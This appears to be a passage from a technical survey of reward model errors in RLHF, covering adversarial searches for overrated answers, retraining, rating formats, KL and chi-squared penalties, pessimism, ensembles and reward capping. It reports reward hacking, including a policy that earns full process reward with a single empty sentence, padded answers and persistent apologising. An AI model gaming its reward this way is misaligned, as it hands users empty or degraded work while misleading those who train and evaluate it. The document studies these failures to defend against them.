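Gibberish is easy to recognise, and a developer could filter much of it out. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for reward model errors on text closer to ordinary writing. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. They count an answer as a success when the target model scores it above an ordinary answer but a judge prefers the ordinary one.

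They tried it on three leading reward models. The table's last column gives the human judges' success rate for a policy that had simply trained against the target for too long.

| Target model | Flaw found | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Ordinary overtraining, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
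| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Bukharin and colleagues summarise these results as success rates of over 80%, which roughly matches the human judgements but not those of every AI judge. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Llama 405B rated the answer as worse only 24% of the time. They suggest that the same answers may also mislead AI judges. Their scoring rule may have lowered the figure too, because it required an AI judge to give the same verdict with the answers in either order. The human percentages come from about 50 pairs per method, so each could easily be off by several points.

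Each reward model had a different flaw. Nonsense answers that scored high on one Nemotron model did not score high on the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. More answers would probably transfer if the flaws came mainly from annotators' shared tastes. The pattern better fits errors that depend on how each model extrapolated, although the models' different training data may also explain it.

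### When disagreement is informative

Bukharin and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between reward models is a sign of a bad answer. They trained two reward models on the same comparisons in different orders and used a larger model as the gold reward. On ordinary answers, the correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. On answers from the adversarial policy, the correlation was −0.70, so answers with more disagreement tended to have lower gold rewards.

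Some of that second figure results from how the search works, since it looks for answers that the second reward model scores very low. If the second model is usually right about them, strong disagreement will correlate with low quality. The contrast still matters in practice because some developers subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward during reinforcement learning. This penalty mostly adds noise as long as the policy writes ordinary answers.

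Adv-RM would probably also miss an error that both reward models share, such as the overrated lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### Retraining on the errors

Developers can use the overrated answers a search finds as training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial answer with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary one as preferred, without asking annotators. The original data lacked such comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar answers. They added about 1,000 pairs to it, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

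They then trained policies against the new reward models. With real preference data, quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In a separate experiment with a gold reward model, peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which would not have revealed the difference. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard training.

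Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the examples were too similar to one another, so the reward model overfitted to them.

To correct the reward models' errors, Pathmanathan and Huang used the underrated good answers and overrated bad ones from their search to add about 10% more pairs to two safety datasets. Reward models trained on the larger datasets handled padded, repetitive and misspelt text better on average, but capital letters slightly worse. On ordinary test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs.

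In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested reward models with several kinds of search, including ones that made small spelling changes, substituted words or inserted unrelated sentences. Training against one kind often didn't help against the others. Combining methods gave broader protection and reduced reward hacking in later reinforcement learning.

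### When a search finds little

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two reward models. They also searched for text that the larger model, Starling 7B, would score highly, by changing tokens in a 133-token text. The best result scored 2.24, while ordinary answers from a Llama chat model averaged 0.33. This gain is much smaller than those Zhang and colleagues found, although scores from different reward models have no common scale.

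The text was also very improbable, with a natural log probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a policy that wrote this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the Llama model, and its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points. With the same KL divergence, a policy could restrict itself to the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of its ordinary answers.

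This is reassuring about the texts the search examined, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a stronger optimiser might find more. Their texts were also short, and a search confined to 133 tokens could not have found the high scores that appeared only after 1,792 tokens in the length experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

Tamber and colleagues show that a reward model can look more robust than it is when the search is too small. They allowed up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates in each, or about 131,000 candidates for a single answer. A failed search is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large it was.

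### Would ordinary training reach these texts?

A policy won't necessarily learn to write gibberish just because some gibberish scores highly. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and their substitution made every text gibberish from the first step. An ordinary policy starts with sensible answers and is very unlikely to produce high-scoring gibberish by chance.

A KL penalty makes it even less likely. With β at 0.1, the earlier formula implies that an answer scoring 26 points above all others makes up half of the ideal policy's output when its probability under the reference policy is e^(−260). A text of 2,048 tokens would reach this threshold only if the reference policy gave each token a probability of about 88%. The text that Kwa and colleagues found had a probability of about e^(−10) per token, and at that rate a text of only 26 tokens would already be down to e^(−260).

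Repetitive gibberish may incur a smaller KL penalty, because a language model soon assigns high probability to a phrase that keeps recurring. The probabilities of many similar texts would also add together, and a smaller β would raise the KL budget in proportion. The calculation suggests that a reasonable KL penalty would keep a policy away from most such texts, but it can't rule out all of them.

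Ordinary training found fewer serious errors than adversarial training in the experiments by Bukharin and colleagues. When they trained ordinary policies for three times the best number of steps, the policies often still gave good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. In the experiment with a gold reward model, only 1.3% of these policies' answers to test prompts had both an above-average score from the target reward model and a gold reward in roughly the bottom 5%, compared with all of the adversarial policy's answers.

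Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, studied process reward models, which score the individual steps of a mathematical solution and do not learn from pairs of answers. They first searched for strings of tokens that would raise the score of a flawed solution. On one small Skywork model, adding 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a Qwen model, every string the search found lowered the score.

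They then trained a policy against each of the two models with ordinary reinforcement learning. With the Qwen model, the reward rose to 1.0 within 100 steps, while the policy's accuracy on competition problems fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistakes, so the model had no step to penalise. With the Skywork model, the reward rose above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4%. That policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions, and rewording them without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in reward.

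Reinforcement learning probably succeeded where the token search had failed because the policy could replace the whole answer, while the search could only add to the flawed solution. The policy was also a small model facing very hard problems, so it had little chance of raising its reward by solving them. A more capable policy might have had less to gain from empty or wrong answers, but Tiwari and colleagues did not test one.

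## Would ratings or other preference models supply the missing anchor?

Zhao notes two separate limitations of reward models trained on comparisons. Their scores are not absolute measurements, and the training data do not fully determine the scores of answers outside their coverage. Having annotators grade each answer on its own would remove only the first limitation. Every score would have a fixed meaning, and an absurd answer would presumably get a low grade if someone graded it, but the grades would still not fully determine the scores of answers that nobody graded.

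### What a rating fixes

In the earlier example, annotators compared answer A only with B and C only with D. If they instead rated each answer from 1 to 5, the averages might be 4 for A, 3 for B, 1.2 for C and 1.1 for D. A reward model can learn these ratings by regression, minimising the squared difference between its scores and the ratings. Adding a constant to every score would now raise the loss, and so would moving C and D up together. Best-of-n would return A, which is a sensible explanation. Ratings also make scores comparable between prompts.

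Suppose the rated answers run from 100 to 300 tokens, and the average rating rises steadily with length from 3.0 to 3.6. A linear regression fitted to these ratings adds 0.3 points per 100 tokens, and keeps adding them for answers longer than 300 tokens. But suppose, as before, that people tire of detail after 300 tokens, so the rating they would give falls by 0.3 points per 100 tokens until it reaches 1.

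| Length in tokens | Regression line | Line capped at 5 | Rating people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 600 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 8.7 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Both the line and the curve fit all the ratings in the data. Capping the output limits every error to 4 points, but the capped model still gives the best possible score to an answer that deserves the worst.

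How much a cap helps in reinforcement learning depends on the size of its range relative to β. If ordinary answers score 3.6 and the model wrongly gives a rare bad one a 5, the gap is 1.4 points. In an earlier example with β at 0.1, a gap of that size was enough to turn a one-in-a-million answer into more than half of the best policy's output.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Ratings and comparisons usually come from different datasets, so it is hard to tell whether the format or the data causes a difference. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons for answers that already had ratings, then trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each kind of label. On RewardBench, the model trained by regression on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, and the one trained on comparisons with the plain Bradley–Terry loss scored 91.5.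 Weighting each pair by how strongly annotators preferred the chosen answer raised the Bradley–Terry score to 92.7, and starting the weighted training from the regression model raised it to 93.7.

Ratings and pairwise comparisons each recorded something the other missed. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so a five-point scale hides real differences. But two low ratings can show that both answers are bad, which a win or a loss can't. Annotators making comparisons could mark both answers as too bad for a winner to matter, but Wang and colleagues excluded those judgements from the training data.

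*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) found a large advantage for regression across many base models, though the advantage was much smaller for the stronger models. Its comparison data left out pairs in which annotators could not tell the two answers apart, which may explain part of the advantage. All these results are on benchmark pairs, so they don't show which format holds up better under optimisation.

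### Training on both kinds of label

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran optimisation experiments in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their reward model has two linear heads on the same hidden state. One head uses the Bradley–Terry loss to learn from comparisons. The other uses regression to predict ratings of an answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training minimises the sum of the two losses.

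They tested the comparison head on held-out pairs from Unified-Feedback, the source of its training data, and on two datasets from other sources. The table gives accuracy for models based on Gemma-2B.

| Test data | 40,000 pairs | 40,000 pairs plus ratings | 400,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs plus ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (familiar) | 68.8% | 72.9% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 83.2% |
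| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 73.0% | 71.2% | 73.4% |

Ratings helped most on HHH-Alignment, a set of pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The gain on MT-Bench was no larger than on familiar data. With 400,000 pairs, an ensemble of three models without ratings scored 73.7% on MT-Bench, slightly better than with ratings.

Zhang and colleagues optimised against the reward models using reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and best-of-n with up to 405 answers. When the policy's prompts came from the same source as the reward model's training data, reinforcement learning against the plain model raised the gold reward slowly and then lowered it, while the proxy reward kept rising. With the joint model, the gold reward rose throughout. The joint model also did best when the prompts came from a different dataset. In that setting, though, a plain model based on the larger Mistral-7B showed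 no clear reward hacking either, so some of the reward hacking with Gemma may have been due to its smaller size.

Adding the scores of two separately trained models, one for each kind of label, worked less well. In best-of-n with the unfamiliar prompts, this combination did worse than the comparison model alone. Zhang and colleagues blame the weak rating model, which was trained on far less data.

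The fixed zero point of the ratings can't explain the success of joint training. The comparison head alone worked about as well as the average of both heads, and its loss still doesn't change when a constant is added to all its scores. The ratings must have helped through the features that the two heads share. The joint model's rating head scored answers as more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent after reinforcement learning against the plain Gemma model. Learning to predict these qualities separately may help the network tell them apart.

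Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a high comparison score guarantees a minimum average rating. But the rating in the theorem is the model's own prediction, which could be wrong about the same answers as the comparison score. The proof also assumes that the compared answers differ along every direction of the feature space. That assumption fails in the cases that cause trouble, where unfamiliar answers differ along directions missing from the data.

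### A classifier in place of Bradley–Terry

Sun and colleagues question whether reward models need the Bradley–Terry loss. They argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, which is enough for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They propose training an ordinary classifier on single answers, each labelled as having won or lost its comparison, and using the classifier's log-odds of winning as the score.

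This score has a natural zero, at a 50% chance of winning, but its meaning depends on the opponents. In the four-answer example, a classifier that exactly fits the win rates (75% for A and 60% for C) scores A at 1.10, C at 0.41, D at −0.41 and B at −1.10. B is a sensible explanation, but both repetitive texts outscore it because it faced a stronger opponent. The relation between the two groups' scores was arbitrary before, and the classifier makes it definite but wrong. Drawing opponents at random from one common pool would avoid this.

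Sun and colleagues also see no reason to compare only answers to the same prompt. They prove that, for a broad class of score distributions, comparing answers to different prompts increases the share of correct labels, because such answers tend to differ more in quality. These comparisons would also fix the free constants between prompts. But both answers would still come from the pool the developer sampled.

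### A probability for each rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) builds a bounded scale into the reward model. For each answer, the model assigns a probability to each whole-number rating from 1 to 9. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer. The final score is the average rating, so it lies between 1 and 9.

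Bounding the scale doesn't by itself determine where an answer belongs on it. A model that puts all its probability on 9 for the chosen answer and on 1 for the rejected one fits the pair perfectly, but so does a model that puts it all on 3 and 2. When the two answers' score distributions overlap, training pushes the chosen answer towards 9 and the rejected one towards 1, even if both answers are mediocre.

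The paper therefore adds labels of good, normal and bad, and trains the model to score those answers 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. For a 32-billion-parameter model, this cut the calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%. Average accuracy across four benchmarks barely changed, from 74.2% to 73.9%. The labels evidently improved the scores' calibration more than their ranking of answers. The tests covered answers from benchmarks and a set chosen by experts, not answers that a policy had optimised.

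### Models that take two answers at once

General preference models take a prompt and two answers and return the probability that people would prefer one to the other, without scoring either answer on its own. This allows them to represent cycles, which Bradley–Terry scores can't. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. People might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity.

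To represent a cycle, a model needs to score answers in pairs, with a score that changes sign when the two answers swap places. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) calls this property skew-symmetry. For example, suppose a model represents each answer by two numbers and scores (a, b) against (c, d) as ad − bc. If three answers lie at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, each beats the next with a score of 0.87, which means it wins 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model can order at most two of these three pairs correctly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) confirmed this advantage over Bradley–Terry on cyclic preferences constructed from UltraFeedback.

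It is unclear how much this matters for ordinary preferences, since Xing found that ignoring cycles in Chatbot Arena votes lost only a tiny amount of predictive information. The extra freedom also means that more comparisons are needed. Four answers, A, B, C and D, form six pairs. If annotators compare only A with B and C with D, Bradley–Terry scores leave one number undetermined, while a model that can give every pair its own probability leaves four. Comparing B with C as well would determine the remaining Bradley–Terry number but leave three probabilities undetermined in the unrestricted model.

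Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, argue that this freedom can make general preference models easier to exploit. They consider K answers to one prompt and n judgements of every possible pair. They assume that the true preference probabilities come from single scores, with

P(i preferred to j) = 1/2 + r_i − r_j.

One estimator uses each pair's own win rate, based on n judgements. The other estimates each answer's score from all K − 1 of its comparisons, then takes differences. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

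pair by pair: √(log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n))

through scores: √(2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / (nK²)).

The ratio of these bounds grows roughly as √K. With 100 judgements per pair and 95% confidence, they come to:

| Number of answers K | Bound, pair by pair | Bound, through scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 6.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.015 | 20 |

The gap could matter because a policy that searches for the most overrated answer benefits from the largest error. But the calculation compares upper limits on the errors, not the errors themselves, and Formenti and colleagues call it a toy example. Actual preference models share features between pairs, so they pool some information. Annotators also judge every pair in the example, so its errors come from limited labelling rather than from answers missing from the data. If people's preferences formed cycles, the score-based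 estimator would also have an error that no amount of data could remove.

### A game that looks for errors

Formenti and colleagues propose finding a preference model's errors through a game between two language models. The Leader answers a prompt. The Follower is given that answer and is trained to write an alternative that makes five preference models disagree about which is better. The Leader is trained to write answers that keep disagreement low. KL penalties limit how far both language models move from their starting points. Annotators could then label the pairs that caused the most disagreement.

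In their test, another language model supplied the correct preferences. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of held-out pairs in the tenth where its members disagreed least, and on 59.4% in the tenth where they disagreed most. Playing the game raised the share of pairs above a fixed disagreement threshold from 10% to 33.7%. The share of pairs that were above the threshold and that the ensemble judged incorrectly rose from 4.4% to 9.6%.

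Those figures count errors per pair generated, but labeling pairs costs more than generating them. The ensemble misjudged 29.7% of the trained players' high-disagreement pairs, compared with roughly 44% of the untrained models'. Even without selecting for disagreement, it misjudged 34.3% of the untrained models' pairs. An annotator looking for errors would therefore have found more per label without the game. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether retraining on the errors makes the preference models more robust.

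### How much the format matters

Pairwise comparisons leave the scores for each prompt free to shift by a constant, and they can leave groups of judged answers with no comparisons linking them. Ratings solve both problems. But gibberish gets high scores because annotators never saw anything like it in either format, so someone has to find such a text before ratings or comparisons can help. A rating of 1 would then anchor it, but so would a comparison in which it loses to an ordinary answer, which is how Bukharin and colleagues repaired their reward models.

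The experiments so far do not rule out a smaller effect of format on how reward models extrapolate. Wang and colleagues used the same answers for both kinds of model but did not compare how well the models withstand optimisation. Zhang and colleagues optimised policies but gave their joint model extra labels. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train one model on ratings and another on comparisons of the same answers, then optimise a policy against each.

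## What limits the damage outside the data?

Nobody can label every answer a policy might learn to write, so a reward model will always have to extrapolate to score some of them. Developers can limit the damage by keeping the policy close to answers like those in the training data, lowering the scores they trust least, capping the reward, or collecting new comparisons as the policy changes.

### What a KL penalty bounds

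A KL penalty limits how often a policy can produce answers that the reference policy almost never produces. Suppose the reference policy assigns a total probability of 10^−40 to a large set of strange answers. A policy with a KL divergence of 3 nats from the reference can draw at most about 3% of its answers from that set. At 30 nats, the limit is about a third.

These limits still leave room for harm. Drawing 1% of all output from the set requires a KL divergence of only about 0.87 nats, slightly more than best-of-5 sampling. A policy that gives one user in a hundred gibberish can therefore be very close to the reference policy by this measure. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the scores have a heavy tail, no KL limit caps the average score.

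*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes adding a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, χ², which reacts much more strongly to rare answers. It depends on the average density ratio across the new policy's answers:

1 + 2χ² = average of π(y) / π_ref(y), over answers y written by π.

For the policy that writes strange answers 1% of the time, this average is about 10^36. It limits how errors carry over from one policy to another, because the square of the reward model's average error on the new policy's answers is at most this average times the model's average squared error on the reference policy's answers.

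Under a chi-squared penalty, an answer's probability grows roughly in proportion to its score instead of exponentially. In an earlier example, which used a KL penalty with β at 0.1, a score 1.4 points too high turned a one-in-a-million answer into 55% of the best policy's output. A chi-squared penalty of the same strength would reduce that share to about 15 in a million. But the chi-squared penalty would hold back a rare, excellent answer just as much.

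The strength of a KL penalty is also hard to choose. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows, for a simplified policy, that coming within ε of the best possible average reward requires a penalty coefficient of order ε. A penalty that weak lets training reduce the probability of the best answers, and strongly counteracts this only after that probability has fallen exponentially.

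Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 gave a lower proxy reward but a higher win rate. The results are compatible, because a run of fixed length goes further past the best stopping point when the penalty is weak.

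### Penalising tokens that the data lack

A KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, but the reward model's accuracy depends on distance from its training data. These distances can differ because an answer might be common in the preference data and rare under the reference policy, or the reverse.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the reward model's original language-model head beside the new scoring head, and train the language-model head to predict the next token in the preference data. They call a token supported if this head gives it a non-zero probability after the text so far. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, so in practice the rule needs a small cut-off.

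The method then applies the penalty through the critic, a second network that estimates the final reward from an unfinished answer. If the policy picks an unsupported token, the method sets the estimate to the lowest possible value. Supported tokens keep their usual estimates as long as the policy picks only supported tokens. Dai and colleagues prove that the idealised procedure converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

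To test whether unsupported tokens signal unreliable scores, the researchers collected answers written during reinforcement learning and paired each with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the answers contained only supported tokens, about as often as on its ordinary test set, but on only 58.1% when they contained unsupported tokens.

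Dai and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxy reward models of three sizes. With their method, the gold reward rose throughout training. Most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, led to overoptimisation, and the number of unsupported tokens per answer rose sharply when this happened. Their method also avoided overoptimisation at KL divergences larger than those at which KL-penalised policies failed. These results all come from a synthetic gold model, and Dai and colleagues note that human preferences vary more.

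The method checks support one token at a time, so it can miss padding. Each sentence in a padded answer may plausibly follow the one before, in which case every token counts as supported even when the answer is longer than any in the data. The head that estimates support is also a neural network, and like the reward model, it has to extrapolate on unusual text. Some prompts may have no supported answers at all, a problem Dai and colleagues leave for later work.

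### Choosing by the lowest plausible score

A developer can allow unfamiliar answers but lower each score according to how little evidence supports it. This approach, called pessimism, comes from research on learning from fixed datasets. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that it can succeed where trusting the fitted scores fails.

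Their example has four possible answers, described by two features. The first feature lowers the true reward by 1 point, and the second raises it by 0.1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Annotators compare P with Q many times and Q with R only once. The many comparisons reveal the value of the second feature accurately, but the only evidence about the first is the single comparison of Q with R. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, Q wins that comparison 27% of the time, and the fitted model then treats the first feature as an advantage. A policy that simply maximises the fitted score will then write P or Q and lose at least a full point compared with S. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays at 0.1 or more however many times annotators compare P with Q.

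The pessimistic policy considers every set of feature values that is reasonably consistent with the data, and scores each answer by the lowest score any of them gives it. As long as the true values are among those considered, P's lowest score can't exceed −0.9. S differs from R only in the second feature, whose value the data determine well, so S's lowest score is close to 0.1. The policy therefore picks S, although S appears in none of the comparisons. With n comparisons, the policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

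For a linear head on fixed features φ, this amounts to subtracting a penalty:

pessimistic score = fitted score − c · √[(φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v)].

Here v is the feature vector of a reference answer, c sets the degree of caution, and Σ is the average of the squared feature differences between compared answers (a matrix, because there are many features). The penalty is larger when the answer differs from the reference answer in ways that annotators rarely or never compared.

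The guarantee is weaker when the data covers the best answer poorly. A pessimistic policy will usually not choose an excellent answer of a kind nobody compared. The theorem also assumes fixed features and a reward that is linear in them. Zhu and colleagues say the procedure may not be directly usable with a full neural network, and they offer their analysis as a reason for the KL-type penalties that developers already use.

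*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty for neural networks. The penalty measures how far an answer's features lie from those typical of the supervised model that precedes reinforcement learning, and gives more weight to distance in directions where that model's answers vary little. This distance is calculated from sampled answers rather than comparisons, so it can show that an answer is unusual but not whether annotators ever judged anything like it.

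### Several reward models instead of one

Training several reward models is another way to estimate uncertainty. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) started from the same pretrained network and trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the head's starting values and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

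Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules follow from one formula:

−β log [average of e^(−r/β)],

where the average runs over the plausible scores r for an answer and β is the KL coefficient. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one the lowest score. Keeping only the first correction to the mean gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

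Suppose all five models score a good answer at 1.5. They score one bad answer at 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 6.0, and all five score another bad answer at 6.0. The rules then produce these combined scores.

| Rule | Good answer | Bad answer, one model wrong | Bad answer, all models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 2.04 | 6.0 |
| Lowest score | 1.5 | 0.9 | 6.0 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.5 | 0.07 | 6.0 |
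| Hahami and colleagues' formula, β = 1 | 1.5 | 1.27 | 6.0 |

Every rule except the mean rejects the answer that one model overrates, but none rejects the answer that all five overrate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between ensemble members cannot reveal an error they all share, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the variance unchanged.

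Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model to label their data, and in one version they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. For best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models achieved a higher final gold reward than a single model, by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Neither of the two cautious rules led to overoptimisation, but averaging the scores did when the labels were noisy.

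In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality the policy reached.

Later results were less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles could share errors even when their members had separate pretraining, and Dai and colleagues still saw overoptimisation with their ensembles. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) asked four language models from different families whether a solution was right and averaged their judgements. The policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first and then fell, while the average judgement kept rising. Averaging is the least cautious rule, so this experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the policy had been trained on the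 lowest of the four judgements.

Newer methods try to estimate uncertainty without relying only on an ensemble. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, separates ambiguity in people's preferences from uncertainty due to limited training data. Some reward models predict a spread of scores instead of a single one, and the spread mainly reflects how much annotators disagree. The spread can be large for a familiar but controversial answer and small for gibberish, so it is the wrong measure for detecting extrapolation. Bayesian reward models, which keep a range of plausible weights, try to estimate the uncertainty due to limited training data instead.

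*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of an error range from the size of the errors on held-out examples. It gives unreliable scores less weight in reinforcement learning and reports less reward hacking on three datasets. But standard conformal guarantees require new examples to resemble the held-out ones, and the answers being scored resemble them less and less as reinforcement learning proceeds.

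For best-of-n, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a learned penalty from each answer's reward, meant to be larger for less typical answers. *RewardUQ* (2026) systematically compared several uncertainty methods and found that the size and initialisation of the underlying model mattered most. Starting from a better model may therefore improve uncertainty estimates more than using a more sophisticated method.

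Caution can also help in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy that mostly writes texts absent from the data can have the lowest DPO loss. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) add that when each answer appears in only one pair, the coefficient β can slow training towards such a policy but cannot change where training ends.

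One alternative to DPO first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains the policy so that its implicit reward margins match the reward model's. If the reward model's margin is 2 and β is 0.1, training should raise the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's to e^20 times its value under the reference policy, and no further. A pessimistic version uses a family of reward models and maximises the improvement under the least favourable one. It performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and much better on deliberately biased data. But the policy can still copy an error that every model in the family makes.

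### Capping the reward

A developer can also leave the reward model's scores alone and limit how much reward a high score earns. Fu and colleagues use the logistic function:

reward = σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. Subtracting r_ref also removes the prompt's free constant, which would otherwise decide how close each prompt's answers come to the cap.

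In the earlier worked example, every 100 extra tokens added 0.405 points whether or not the answer was correct. Suppose a policy pads an answer that initially scores the same as the reference answer.

| Extra tokens | Raw score above reference | Capped reward | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | – |
| 500 | 2.03 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 4.05 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 8.11 | 0.9997 | 0.02 |

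The last thousand tokens add over 4 points to the raw score but almost nothing to the reward, so training does little to encourage them. The first 500 tokens still raise the reward substantially. A cap therefore stops a policy from pushing a feature to extremes, but the policy can still exploit the feature.

The cap also shrinks the differences among good answers. Suppose one answer scores 4 points above the reference and another scores 6. The reward model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring one 88% of the time, but the capped rewards are 0.982 and 0.998. With β at 0.1, the best policy would favour the higher-scoring answer by only 17%. The cap doesn't change best-of-n selection, because it preserves the order of the scores.

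If rewards are capped between 0 and 1 and training includes a KL penalty with coefficient β, the best policy can multiply an answer's probability by at most e^(1/β). With β at 0.1, this limit is about 22,000, so the probability of an answer that the reference policy produces once in a billion tries stays below 1 in 45,000. But Fu and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.005, for which the limit is e^200, or nearly 10^87. A limit that large can't explain their good results. They suggest that the critic learns more reliably when rewards stay small, which keeps the policy's updates stable.

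The table compares several ways of adjusting rewards, each used to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for one pass over the prompts. It gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 against the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Raw score rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
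| Score from an average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% |
| Logistic function of the score above reference | 70.8% |

Clipping failed even though it also bounds the reward. Its limits follow the running mean, so they can rise with the policy's scores. A fixed ceiling worked better, and lowering it reduced reward hacking further.

The logistic cap mainly made training more stable. Fu and colleagues report that it barely improved the best checkpoint, so a developer who stopped the uncapped run at its best checkpoint would have done almost as well. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, an algorithm without a critic. One of their four base models showed no obvious collapse even with raw scores.

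Limiting the proxy reward does not keep quality steady either. Dai and colleagues tested a method that kept the proxy reward near a chosen threshold, but the gold reward continued to change, because answers with the same score can differ in quality.

### Fresh comparisons and new exploits

The remedies so far limit the use of unreliable scores, but new comparisons between the current policy's answers and ordinary ones can correct the scores themselves. Bukharin and colleagues found such pairs by deliberately searching for them, but a developer can also collect them during training. Zhu and colleagues' analysis suggests first labeling the pairs whose features differ in directions that earlier comparisons covered poorly.

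Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. A comparison between a needless apology and a direct answer would have exposed the error.

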